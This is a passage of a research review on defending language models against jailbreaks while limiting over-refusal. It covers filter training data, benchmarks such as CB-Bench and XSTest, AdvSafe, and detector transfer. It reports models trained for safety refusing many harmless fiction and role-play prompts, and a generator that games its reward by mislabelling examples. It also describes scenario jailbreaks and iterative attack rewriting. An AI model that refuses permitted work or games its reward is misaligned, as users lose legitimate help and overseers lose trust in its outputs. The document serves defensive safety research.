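Which version is better depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives ten harmless jailbreak-like prompts for every harmful one. Compared with the original 8B model, the version trained on the hardest prompts would refuse about 42 more harmless prompts for each attack it stopped, and the version trained on a random half would refuse about 21 more. The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption, and it could be much higher on a service for fiction writers.

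The way researchers collect harmless examples may also limit which mistaken refusals they can fix. Gupta and colleagues kept a harmless prompt only if the model answered it at least once in four tries, which removed about 9% of the prompts for the 8B model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 18 types of harmless prompt, including dark themes presented openly as fiction, but also drops prompts that the target model won't answer. This filtering ensures that each remaining prompt has a helpful answer to train on, but it removes the harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently. A person or another model would have to write the answers to those.

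### Matched pairs for small filters

A filter learns more from harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two filters, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 1.26 million synthetic prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are everyday requests. A generator writes harmful and harmless prompts in pairs that share a tone and vocabulary but differ in purpose. For example, a prompt about arson might be paired with one from someone studying fire investigation.

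The generator also writes both twins in the same style, modeled on real prompts. As in GoalFrameBench, this makes it harder for a filter to guess the label from the style. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses similar pairs to train filters for AI agents.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard filter missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger filter flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. These are good results for such small models, but they don't measure how much the twins contributed.

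HaloGuard's pairs may also be less balanced for fiction than for vocabulary. The most dangerous subjects appear in every format, including role-play, while some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects may appear only as direct requests. The generator also rejects a harmless twin written from a wrongdoer's point of view, even in fiction, because the designers treat it as a mislabelled jailbreak. This rule keeps disguised attacks out of the harmless half but excludes crime fiction narrated by a burglar. Creative writing among the everyday requests may partly compensate.

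Generated labels can also be wrong. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a filter with only 300 million parameters. They rewarded a generator for producing examples that were hard for the filter to classify. The generator soon began producing unsafe text labeled safe and safe text labeled unsafe, because wrong labels are an easy way to increase a filter's errors. Training on a harmful story labeled "safe" would teach the filter to let such stories through.

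Ordinary fine-tuning of the generator on difficult examples worked better, though not on every measure. After the filter trained on 10,000 prompts from this generator, its F1 rose on three of four test sets. On ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the filter ranks prompts across all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. F1 was measured at a fixed threshold, so changing the threshold might recover the loss. Ilin and colleagues didn't report how often the filter flagged harmless prompts.

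### Over-refusal tests with and without stories

XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes 250 short, harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly flagged 4.80% of them, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for another filter, a difference of two prompts. More importantly, a filter can handle every double meaning in XSTest correctly and still flag a chapter of a novel.

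A test for scenario filters therefore needs harmless stories. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) includes harmless role-play tasks alongside plain instructions, but its standard for harmlessness is debatable. The example given to the prompt generator casts the model as a college admissions officer who is under threat and is asked how to identify applicants' race. Flagging this prompt may be justified, in which case it would be unfair to count the flag as an error.

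### Judging outcomes instead of alarming words

Another approach trains a model to reason about the consequences of its answer. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks and over-refusal both happen because models react to how a request sounds instead of its likely consequences.

The CB-Bench test contains 600 prompts in 150 groups of four. Each prompt joins a background sentence to a question. Within a group, the background suggests either an ordinary purpose or a suspicious one, and the question is either harmful or harmless to answer. A harmful question with an ordinary background resembles a scenario jailbreak. An example of a harmless question with a suspicious background would be a self-confessed burglar asking about the legal penalty for burglary.

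Among harmful questions that the model refuses with the suspicious background, the jailbreak rate is the share it answers with the ordinary one. Among harmless questions that the model answers with the ordinary background, the over-refusal rate is the share it refuses with the suspicious one.

For training, Wu and colleagues collected 2,400 harmful prompts, three quarters of them disguised, and 1,600 harmless prompts that sound alarming. A larger model wrote answers with reasoning about consequences, and a safety classifier screened them. The researchers compared this data with two alternatives built from the same prompt pool, one with general safety reasoning and one with no reasoning.

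| Model | Reasoning in the training data | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No extra training | 60.6% | 26.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 14.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General safety | 19.5% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | No extra training | 70.1% | 17.3% | 70.7% |
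| Mistral 7B | None | 8.7% | 74.2% | 41.9% |
| Mistral 7B | General safety | 24.6% | 52.9% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Consequences | 20.0% | 51.3% | 67.9% |

Training on consequences greatly reduced jailbreaks, but over-refusal on CB-Bench doubled for Qwen and tripled for Mistral. Over-refusal fell only for Qwen on XSTest, although Wu and colleagues say that their training reduces it.

Reasoning about consequences lowered over-refusal by 16 to 23 percentage points compared with no reasoning. Reasoning about general safety instead changed over-refusal by under 2 points and jailbreaks by 3 to 5. These small differences are weak evidence for reasoning about consequences in particular, because GPT-4o, which scored the answers, agreed with human raters about refusals on only 79% of a sample of 100.

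The mix of training prompts may explain some of the over-refusal. Half the disguised harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, but none of the harmless prompts came from its harmless role-play. Some refusals on CB-Bench may also be defensible, since the suspicious backgrounds include plans to cause harm, which are also grounds for refusal under OpenAI's policy. The 53.2% and 51.3% figures therefore probably overstate how much over-refusal would affect ordinary users.

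*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvSafe, a method that trains smaller reasoning models on explanations of successful jailbreaks. An attacking model rewrites 1,000 harmful requests until each one succeeds against DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek then explains the hidden intent, how the disguise worked and how to defend against it, before writing a refusal. Average attack success across four benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 6.7% for a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, and from 56.9% to 20.6% for one with 14 billion.

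The explanations mattered far more than exposure to the jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues trained the smaller model on the same prompts with only the final refusals, attack success was 62.6%. When they left out any one of the explanation's three parts, attack success was between 30% and 34%.

Every AdvSafe training example ends in a refusal. The average score on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge barely changed, from 64.7% before training to 65.2% after. Those tests contain no harmless role-play, so they can't show whether AdvSafe has the side effect that Gupta and colleagues found. The main results don't measure over-refusal.

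### Whether the training transfers

A safeguard trained on one generator's stories might learn to recognise that generator's style and miss stories from another. The cleanest test would have two generators write stories around the same harmful and harmless requests, then train the safeguard on one generator's stories and test it on the other's. None of these studies did this with a pair of generators such as GUARD and AutoRed, but several held out a whole collection of prompts or an attack method for testing.

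AdvSafe did well against attacks it had not used in training. On HarmBench requests, PAIR's success rate fell from 38.8% to 1.3%, GCG's from 29.8% to 1.3%, and that of human-written jailbreaks from 39.9% to 0.4%. The attack that had produced the training data remained the strongest, though its success rate fell from 72.8% to 18.0%. These drops could mean that the training transferred well to other attacks, or only that the model had started refusing anything suspicious.

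Gupta and colleagues also measured attack success and refusals of harmless prompts on WildGuardMix, a related collection that they had not used for training. After training on the hardest prompts mixed with harmless ones, attack success on the 8B model was 2.9%, almost unchanged from 3.2%. With the random half, it rose slightly to 4.4%. The model trained on the hardest prompts also refused 51.2% of WildGuardMix's harmless jailbreak-like prompts, up from 20.2%. The 8B model's over-refusal therefore carried over to the new collection with little of the protection, though few attacks had succeeded there even before training. The 3B model gained more protection, with attack success falling from 6.5% to 1.8%.

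Testing a classifier on the same collections of prompts it was trained on can overstate how well it detects attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of four models, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time when training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Fomin held out each collection in turn, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. At the standard threshold, the Llama classifier caught 43% of HarmBench requests when it had not trained on that collection.

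A likely reason for the gap is that a prompt's collection is easy to recognise. Another classifier, using the same kind of activations, identified the collection 89% of the time. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so knowing the collection was often enough to label a prompt correctly. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy on held-out collections by 0.7 points. Removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular collections barely changed the results either, so the cause remains uncertain. The collections also differ in subject and labelling rules, so the generators can't explain the whole gap.

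Detectors can raise false alarms very often on unfamiliar prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared two detectors across 12 pairs of prompt collections, training on one collection in each pair and testing on the other. One detector flagged 47.3% of harmless prompts on average and missed 16.7% of harmful ones. The other flagged 32.6% and missed 26.1%. HaloGuard's error rates are much lower, but its test may have been easier because its generator imitated the style of the training portions of public benchmarks.

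### Encoders and decoders

The type of model used as a filter might also affect transfer. An encoder reads a whole text at once and labels it, while a decoder, the type used in chatbots, reads from left to right and writes its verdict. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two small Ettin encoders to judge responses, using the majority vote of seven other judges as labels. They then tested the encoders on two held-out benchmarks with responses from four newer models.

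The encoder with 400 million parameters missed 14.6% of harmful responses, and Llama Guard 4, a decoder with 12 billion, missed 65.8%. For attacks that set a request in a fictional, academic or professional context, they missed 18.3% and 63.2%. But only 30% of the encoder's flags were correct, compared with 44% for Llama Guard 4. A larger decoder following a detailed scoring guide did better than both overall, missing 11.2% of harmful responses, with 59% of its flags correct, so the ranking evidently didn't depend on whether a model was an encoder or a decoder.

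The labels also make these rates hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues took the labels from the original benchmark prompts and did not label the responses themselves. The two benchmarks consist mostly of hazardous prompts, so most responses should have counted as harmful, but the published rates imply that under 5% did. The labels may therefore not be what the paper describes.

The difference in speed is much clearer. On the same hardware, the smaller encoder, with 150 million parameters, classified about 245 conversations per second, while Llama Guard 4 classified 1.3. An encoder could therefore be the first stage of a cascade, but if it had learned to flag role-play, the slower second stage would spend much of its time checking harmless fiction.
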